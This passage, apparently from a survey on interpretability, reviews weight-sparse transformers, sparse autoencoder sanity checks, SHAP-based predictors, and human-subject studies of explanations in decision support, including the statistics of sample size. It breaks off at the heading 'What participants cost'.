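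At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's across a range of target task losses. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when the team deleted a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network intact.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

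The bracket circuit gave the team a stronger test than counting edges. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close it with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

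Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But the team could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

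The team does not expect to train a competitive language model this way. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one member says that having to train a new model is a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team has also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. If this works more widely, a sparse model could serve as a post-hoc explanation of a dense one.

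### Small circuits can be unreadable or wrong

Gao and colleagues found that even in the small quotation circuit, only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

A small circuit can also give a false picture of how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. The difference was clear on two language tasks, but on a third only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Drori then made up a nonsense task in which the model has to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over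 95% accuracy. The real task it was based on, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can build a circuit for a rule that the model had no reason to learn.

Another experiment compared circuits with the full model on new inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …" with the pronoun for the first person named, here "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by picking the pronoun that does not fit the second name. On sentences with two men or two women, where this shortcut fails, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, so they relied on the shortcut and not the full model's method.

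Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Drori replaced removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits than the averages the OpenAI team used. Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. An algorithm that rewards only small size and low task loss will tend to select the smaller, less faithful circuit.

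*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids circuits and tests whether each weight has a meaning that a short rule can express. The researchers delete one weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write rules for when the weight matters. One such rule is "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it does not:

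score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight works only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when it works everywhere else. A rule with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule reliably scores at least 0.75 on new text and applies to no more than half of it.

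| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model (general text) | 0.4% |

Only Drori's two models share an architecture and training data, so the best estimate of the benefit is 9.6 − 1.5 = 8.1 percentage points, though even these two may differ in loss. The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules, by up to about 30 points before the stricter check on new text, but the order of the four models stays the same. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. At most 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have a reliable rule, though more may have a simple meaning, since the rules can only refer to nearby words.

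### Giving the ordinary model a fair chance

Whether we count edges or nodes can decide which model looks simpler. Suppose ten nodes feed into ten others. A dense network has 100 edges between them, and a network with one nonzero weight in ten has about 10. The second network looks ten times simpler if we count edges, but it has just as many nodes to understand.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in an image classifier after removing 70% or 90% of its weights. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced each model's decisions about that class, and compared circuits only when they reproduced their models equally well. The circuits in the 70% and 90% pruned models had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original's, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The original model's circuits used 15.0% of all nodes, and the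 pruned models' circuits used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

Developers usually train a pruned model further to recover its accuracy, so Zhang also gave the original model this extra training without pruning it. In one comparison, the extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. Without this control, Zhang would have attributed the whole increase to pruning.

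Zhang's study does not contradict the OpenAI team's, because Zhang removed weights from a finished model and removed far fewer of them. But part of the sixteenfold difference OpenAI reports may exist only because its figure counts edges, and a sparse network has fewer edges between any two groups of nodes. Having fewer edges makes a circuit easier to trace but does not make its nodes easier to understand.

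The OpenAI comparison also gave the dense model a weak post-hoc method, which pruned its original neurons and channels. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, offer a stronger one. They approximate a weight matrix of an ordinary trained model as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can look for circuits among these units without training a new model. Yan and colleagues compared the method with transcoders, which are small substitute networks trained to imitate part of a model. They compared circuits only when the two substitutes' losses differed by at most 0.001. Their method needed fewer edges to reach the same performance, with less than 1% of the data.

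Researchers have applied this rewriting method to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. A sparse model that beats a pruned dense model might not beat a dense model rewritten this way. The units' meanings still need checking, because having few edges doesn't guarantee that units are meaningful in either a rewritten model or a sparse one.

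### Turning explanations into predictors

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. One reason to agree, given in the survey by Gao and colleagues, is that many post-hoc methods approximate the model, so their explanations can differ from what the model computes.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much information about a model its explanation loses. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's outputs from it. SHAP, for example, divides one output into contributions from each feature. For a loan applicant, it might attribute +0.10 to income and −0.02 to age. These contributions add up to the model's output by design, but invented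 contributions could have the same total, so a matching sum doesn't show that the explanation is accurate.

Selbæk and Hammer therefore average the contributions over people with similar values of a feature, which gives one curve per feature. For a new person, they read a value from each curve and add the values up:

prediction = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Suppose the constant *a* is 0.30, and a new applicant's income and age add 0.08 and −0.03, so the rebuilt prediction is 0.35. If the black box outputs 0.45 because it treats young people with high incomes differently, the rebuilt prediction is 0.10 too low. The formula looks like an additive model, but its curves come from explanations of the black box rather than from training on the correct answers.

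They tested four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, on 13 real datasets. For the classification datasets, they also measured each predictor's AUC against the right answers. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the right answers | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
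| Linear model trained on the right answers | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's view, but they do not claim to settle the debate. The interpretable additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's, and the AUC of the predictor built from SHAP explanations is only 0.005 lower still. The explanations therefore seem to carry nearly as much information about the task as the additive model does. If so, a hospital could keep the more accurate black box and still show its doctors almost everything the additive model would have shown.

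But the AUC compares the explanation with the right answers, and a doctor who wants to know why the black box gave a certain output needs an explanation that matches the black box. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. An additive model's curves reproduce its outputs exactly, because the model computes them by adding up the curves. So the additive model gains about 20 percentage points of fidelity and loses 0.017 in AUC. That may be a good trade for someone who has to justify each decision, since SHAP curves that average 80% could still be badly wrong about the output for an individual patient.

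The loss in AUC might also be smaller with another interpretable design. The additive model in the study had no terms for pairs of features. Explainable boosting machines can include them and still show each pair's effect in a plot. Selbæk and Hammer add that the debate is about whether people can audit and contest decisions as well, which a fidelity score does not measure.

Their test cannot measure whether anyone understands the explanation, because a program reads the curves and adds them up. An explanation that spread its information over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner. One of their datasets, on spam email, has 57 features and therefore 57 curves.

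Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations do not reliably fill this gap. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked whether the intact or damaged version scored better on each quality measure. On two measures of how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few features, the intact version scored better only 32% and 35% of the time. Noise tends to exaggerate a few features at random, which these measures count as simplicity.

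The study also shows that the best post-hoc method depends on the data, so a comparison should include several. On real data, SHAP reproduced the black boxes better than partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature changes. On artificial data with unrelated features, partial dependence plots were slightly better, as Selbæk and Hammer had proved they should be.

### Random baselines

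An explanation method's good score can come partly from the test itself. Selbæk and Hammer made one set of curves without any explanation method, by averaging each black box's outputs over people with similar feature values. In a version of the test where they rescaled all the curves to fit as well as possible, these curves reproduced 78% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, compared with 82% for SHAP.

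Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied similar controls to the sparse autoencoder, a popular post-hoc tool for language models. It approximates a model's internal activity *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction *d* should represent one meaningful feature, and its value *z* is usually zero. The formula resembles the concept part of Steerling-8B, but training the autoencoder does not change the language model.

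Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth found 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

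They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions that had random parts. In one version, the directions were random and never changed. In another, they started out random and could move only slightly during training. In a third, the encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature, kept its random starting values.

The version with slight movement came close to full training on several measures. It explained 79% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% for full training. A language model could describe its features almost as well (0.88 compared with 0.90). It also did about as well at causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about the language people speak there.

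The directions could move more than "slightly" suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 can then have a component of 0.6 learned from the data, so this version was far from purely random. When the directions could not move at all, the explained variation fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for full training. These two measures distinguish trained directions from random ones. A third measure, which tests whether a single feature can identify a topic or a sentiment, does so less well. In one setting, fixed random directions scored 0.70 on it, the same as trained ones. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a topic by chance.

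Models built to be interpretable need the same controls. Comparing one with an ordinary model shows whether the design helps, and comparing it with a random version shows whether the measure responds to meaning. Srivastava and colleagues' random concept layer already provides a random baseline for CBMs, and Drori's nonsense task can serve as one for weight-sparse transformers. For example, a 10-node circuit for a real task is more impressive if the nonsense task needs 30 nodes than if it needs 12.

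A developer could train a small version of Steerling-8B with the concept labels shuffled between passages, so that each label appears as often as before but no longer fits the text. Concept contribution could stay high, but the alignment rating should fall. The size of the fall would show how much of the rating depends on concepts matching their names.

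## What experiments with people measure

An explanation can be faithful, compact and clearly better than a random one, yet too hard for a person to use. Researchers can find this out only by experimenting with people, and the result depends on the task they choose. For example, people who can predict a model's output from its explanation may still not be able to tell whether the output is right.

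### Predicting the model's output

Early forward simulation studies used models simple enough to work through by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the output of models that researchers usually regard as interpretable, and also the new output after a small change to the input. Participants made more mistakes when the calculation involved more operations.

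Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, separated the effect of a model's presentation from the effect of its accuracy. Participants guessed the prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. For each model, some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted prices. All groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

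People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A fully transparent model can therefore be harder to predict than a black box if there is too much to read. In Steerling-8B, the explanation of a single token can have 20 times as many entries as the eight-feature model has weights.

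If participants can see the explanation while they predict, it may simply give the output away. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, prevented this by separating learning from testing. Their 1,150 participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times. The score compares them with people who learned from the same images without heat maps:

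utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

In the first experiment, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. It was wrong on about half of the images, so knowing about dogs did not help participants predict its answers. People without heat maps averaged 62% over the three rounds, and people with Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 82%, a utility of 1.34. A control group received heat maps unrelated to the model and had a utility of 0.95, slightly worse than no explanation.

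In the second experiment, where the model sorted leaves into two plant families, the best methods reached 1.13. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox, and none of the six heat-map methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not what it detected in them. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, people don't learn which property of the ears matters. With a CBM, they could see that the model detected "pointed ears", provided that the concept's value represents pointed ears.

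The study also compared each method's usefulness to people with its score on a common removal test of faithfulness, which deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest. Methods that scored higher were not more useful. In the two experiments where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the highest scorers.

This result does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. This test, like other removal tests, may measure faithfulness poorly, and each experiment compared only six methods. But a good score on such a test cannot replace an experiment with people.

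*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used pairs of related yes-or-no questions to test how well people predict a language model's answers. Participants might learn how GPT-4 answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's own written explanation and then with it. The explanations improved their predictions.

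Such explanations can be wrong about how a model reached its answer, but they may still show what it has stored about cheetahs and cars, which is enough to predict the next answer. Part of the improvement could also come from practice. Colin and colleagues point out this problem in earlier studies that always put the round without explanations first. When Hong and Roth replaced the participants with language models, the size of the improvement depended strongly on how they had written the second question. If that question already contained helpful facts, a strong model could often predict the answer without an explanation. Two studies may therefore get different results for the usefulness of the same explanations because their questions were written differently.

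### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A birder who predicts that the model will output "tanager" still has to decide whether to believe it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, uses two tasks to measure how well people make this decision. In the agreement task, participants see one output with its explanation and rate their confidence that the output is right. In the distinction task, they see four possible outputs for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and choose the right one. The researchers hid the class names in both tasks so that participants had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge.

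They tested four kinds of explanation, with 50 participants for each combination of method and task. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, while BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are interpretable by design. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The results for the bird photographs were:

| Method | Right outputs believed | Wrong outputs believed | Right class chosen from four, model right | Right class chosen from four, model wrong |
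|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy on the four-way choice. Kim and colleagues report about 40% on this task, and the six results in the table and four more on everyday photographs average 41%. People did much better when the model was right. When it was wrong, which is when a user most needs help, participants with Grad-CAM heat maps scored close to 25%.

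In the agreement task, participants believed about 60% of the wrong outputs, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The study cannot show how much of this belief came from the explanations, because no group saw the outputs without them, and people may assume that a computer is usually right. The difference between the two columns is more informative. Participants believed ProtoPNet's right outputs 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, so its explanations helped them somewhat. With ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points.

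BagNet's results show that a faithful explanation can still be hard to read. The model always chooses the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants could identify its output by picking the reddest of four maps. They did so only 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong, probably because the maps looked alike.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether automatic measures could have predicted their results. Three measures of how well a Grad-CAM heat map covers the object in the photograph had close to zero correlation with participants' confidence in the output.

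### Judging similarity

A prototype explanation makes sense only if the two patches the network matches also look alike to a person. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the matches and compared the ratings with the models' own similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, so the model's scores were almost unrelated to what people considered similar. ProtoPNet's scores had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings either. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that altered images could produce absurd matches, and these results show a mismatch on ordinary photographs too.

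Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise several parts of HIVE's design. HIVE covered only two prototype models on one dataset, and it asked for ratings on a scale, which people use in different ways. It marked prototypes with rectangles that could include much more of the image than the network had responded to. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although the network combines scores from all its prototypes.

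Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified some explanations. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and makes up to ten decisions for a photograph, but participants had to make only the last two. Kim and colleagues shortened the task because the full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies. That was reasonable, but it removed some of the complexity the experiment was supposed to evaluate, and the full tree would probably have done even worse.

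Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals. They outlined the exact area the network responded to, and asked people to choose between two images or two matches instead of rating them. Participants could also answer "both" or "none", so the researchers could calculate how often participants found a prototype or a match acceptable. In a third task, participants predicted the model's output from its ten strongest prototypes.

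| Model | Prototypes people found acceptable | Matches people found similar | Outputs people predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |

For every model, people found less than half of the matches similar. That supports HIVE's finding, even though the two studies used different ways of asking. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can work if a photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it isn't close in absolute terms. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, although the matches looked very dissimilar.

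The high numbers in the last column are less impressive than they look because participants could often find the model's output without looking at the bird. They saw a class number and the strength of the match next to each prototype, so they could choose the class number that appeared most often with strong matches. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing explanations before the test.

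The researchers also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's output. For ProtoPool, 12% of bird images met this condition. So the last column mainly shows that people can follow how the network combines its similarity scores in the final step, not that they understand why it gave those scores.

### Stating a preference

Researchers can also ask people how much they value explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds for education, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for self-driving cars.

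These figures show that people value explanations, but not that explanations are worth giving up that much accuracy. The questions were hypothetical, and participants in the same experiments had believed most of the wrong outputs. They also overestimated how well they understood the method, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how they had done on the task.

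People can also rate explanations almost as highly when they haven't been shown any. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 lay participants play Blackjack with advice from a CBM, then rate the quality of its explanations on a scale with a maximum of 1. For the more accurate of two models, the average rating was 0.78 among people who had seen its concepts and 0.74 among those who had seen only its suggested moves.

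People's stated trust also predicts their behaviour imperfectly. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In the first of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people were more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature black box, but their own price estimates were no closer to its predictions.

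### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It takes two rates to measure this:

R₁ = share of the model's right outputs that the person follows

R₂ = share of the model's wrong outputs that the person overrules

If there are only two possible answers, a person who overrules a wrong output always gets the right answer. With *a* as the model's accuracy, the accuracy of the person and model as a team is

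team accuracy = a × R₁ + (1 − a) × R₂

Suppose birders classify 100 photographs as cardinals or tanagers with the help of a model that classifies 80 of them correctly. Half of the birders also receive explanations that sound convincing whether or not the model is right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Outputs followed | 74 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
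| Right outputs followed (R₁) | 68 of 80, or 85% | 72 of 80, or 90% |
| Wrong outputs overruled (R₂) | 14 of 20, or 70% | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Team accuracy | 82% | 78% |

The explanations increase trust, so birders follow four more correct outputs but also eight more wrong ones, and team accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. The model alone is right 80% of the time. Birders working with the model do better than that without explanations, but worse with them.

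Team accuracy can also hide the problem. If the model were right 95% of the time and the birders kept the same two rates, the explanations would raise team accuracy from 84% to 87%. The birders would still miss 70% of the model's mistakes, but the model would make fewer of them. An experiment that reports only team accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations helped people recognise errors or just made them follow the model more often.

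### Making decisions with the model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the model's prediction of each apartment's price, then asked for their own estimate. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better by copying the model. People who saw the simple model's weights did not make estimates any closer to their model's predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

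Seeing the model's weights even made one kind of mistake harder for people to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights could have noticed the reason, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them.

In a third experiment, participants wrote their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, the difference returned, but it disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the apartment's details. If so, a developer could keep the transparency and avoid the harm by asking users for their own judgement first or by flagging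 unusual cases.

More recent experiments often report the two rates separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right.

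People still treated the display as evidence. When it showed agreement, they followed the advice more often, even when the advice was wrong. When it showed disagreement, their decisions did not change. Written explanations made decisions more accurate by making people follow the advice more, which improves accuracy when most of the advice is right. The explanations did not help people distinguish good advice from bad.

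Mishra and colleagues describe this as a common result. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and another review that found no benefit from adding explanations to an AI system's predictions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) mentions earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes offering explanations only when a user's trust is low, because the user may then ignore good advice.

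### Decisions with concept bottleneck models

The largest of these experiments on CBMs had somewhat better results. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, and others decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant saw ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

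Four groups of participants received different levels of support. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's output. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The fourth could also switch concepts on and off and see how the output changed. Since both tasks had two possible answers, a participant's accuracy when the model was right is R₁, and their accuracy when it was wrong is R₂.

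| Support | Emails, overall | Birds, overall | Birds, model right (R₁) | Birds, model wrong (R₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | About 69% |
| Output only | 81% | 79% | 85% | About 55% |
| Output and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | About 50% |
| Output and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The approximate figures follow from the two columns before them. The participants with no support could not follow or overrule the model, so their figures are just their accuracy on the same birds.)

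In both tasks, seeing the concepts improved people's overall accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points compared with seeing the output alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. These averages combine different effects. People who saw the concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its output. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it is the kind of benefit that explanations are supposed to provide.

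On the bird task, the concepts seem to have led people to follow the model's correct outputs more often without helping them reject its wrong ones. Participants with no help did best on the birds the model misclassified, though none of the differences on those birds was significant.

Bogani and colleagues also examined how people used the editing feature. With the birds, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They were more accurate on birds for which they had changed at least one concept (88%) than on the others (79%). They were not more accurate on emails for which they had done so, perhaps because people agree more easily on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email creates time pressure.

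About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so. Excluding them raises this group's accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the output. But people who choose to use an optional feature may be more careful in general, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never edited made no difference for the emails. That makes carefulness less likely to be the whole explanation, but carefulness may matter more in an unfamiliar task.

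Participants who edited concepts also agreed less than the output-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. In the bird study, they were more accurate but less impressed by the model, the opposite of the birders in the invented example. A developer optimising for trust ratings might have removed concept editing.

Furby and colleagues found less benefit from editing. In the Blackjack study, showing the concepts made people agree with the model more often and play more accurately. People who edited concepts agreed with it even more, but their play was not significantly more accurate.

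Furby and colleagues also tested a CBM with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. The participants diagnosed skin conditions from ten images, on which the model was 70% accurate. They agreed with the model's original output 66% of the time on images where they edited concepts, compared with 82% on the others. The researchers interpret this as evidence that editing brought the experts' trust closer to the model's true accuracy.

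But the experts may have edited concepts because they already doubted the output. Agreeing with about 70% of a model's outputs also helps only if those outputs are the correct ones. Participants who edited concepts diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who never did, so there is no sign that editing helped them choose which outputs to reject.

The experts' edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they did not generally improve the model's output. Only 14 of 93 edits changed the output. When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones automatically, their models usually became more accurate. The experts changed only two or three concepts on each image they edited, and those may not have been the ones that most influenced the output. An automatic editing test can therefore overestimate how much a CBM gains from its users' corrections.

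## The cost of human studies and why they do not scale

Bogani and colleagues recruited 705 people to find out how one kind of model affects decisions on two tasks. A developer who wants to compare several models, or to check thousands of concept names, has to multiply that effort. The number of answers a study has to collect is

answers = items × answers per item × conditions × model versions

A condition is one combination of a model and a kind of support, such as a concept bottleneck model whose concepts people can edit. The study's cost is the number of answers collected across all conditions times the price per answer, which depends on how long the question takes and who answers it.

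Leaving out comparison groups saves money but can make the result impossible to interpret. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier study that found some evidence that interacting with concepts helps people. That study had no group without help, no group that saw only the model's output, and no group that saw the concepts but couldn't change them, so we can't tell which kind of support made the difference.

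A new version of a model may need a new test even if its concepts keep their names, because further training can change what each concept does to the output. Steerling-8B already has three versions.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose people correctly predict 60% of one model's outputs from its explanations and 65% of another's. With a few dozen answers per group, a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. A standard formula gives the number of answers *n* that each group needs:

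n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z_α to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For success rates of 60% and 65%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 answers per group.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain such calculations for surgeons in *Statistical primer*. Their slightly longer formula gives almost the same result. They point out that halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers:

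| Success rates | Independent answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |
| 60% and 62% | About 9,330 |

Experiments on CBMs are often too small to detect differences of the size they find. In Bogani and colleagues' email task, accuracy was 83% with the concepts and 81% with the output alone. Detecting a true difference of that size takes about 5,790 independent answers per group. If the researchers divided their participants evenly, each group gave about 880 answers. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit from concepts or none.

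### Repeated answers about the same item

The formula assumes that every answer is independent. But if ten people judge the same photograph of a cardinal, most of them may succeed because the bird is easy to recognise. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between items. With *m* answers per item, the number of answers a study needs grows by the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula:

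design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample is the number of independent answers that would be as informative as the actual ones. It equals the actual number of answers divided by the design effect. The table shows the effective sample for 1,470 answers at an ICC of 0.1 and at 0.43, the value for one set of ratings of Steerling-8B's concepts.

| Photographs | Answers per photograph | Effective sample, ICC 0.1 | Effective sample, ICC 0.43 |
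|---|---|---|---|
| 1,470 | 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 147 | 10 | 774 | 302 |
| 49 | 30 | 377 | 109 |

More participants cannot fully make up for a lack of photographs. With 147 photographs and an ICC of 0.43, the effective sample size cannot exceed 342, however many people answer. Answers from the same person also resemble each other, so ten answers each from 100 people provide less information than one answer each from 1,000 people.

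The loss is smaller if both groups judge the same photographs, because an easy photograph then raises both groups' scores and much of its effect cancels out of the difference between them.

Studies differ on how to divide a limited number of ratings among items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a comparison of two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses for each. The second paper's method treats disagreement between people as part of what a study measures, which may explain the different advice.

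Accounting for each rater's habits raises the cost further. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so increased the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings.

### What participants cost

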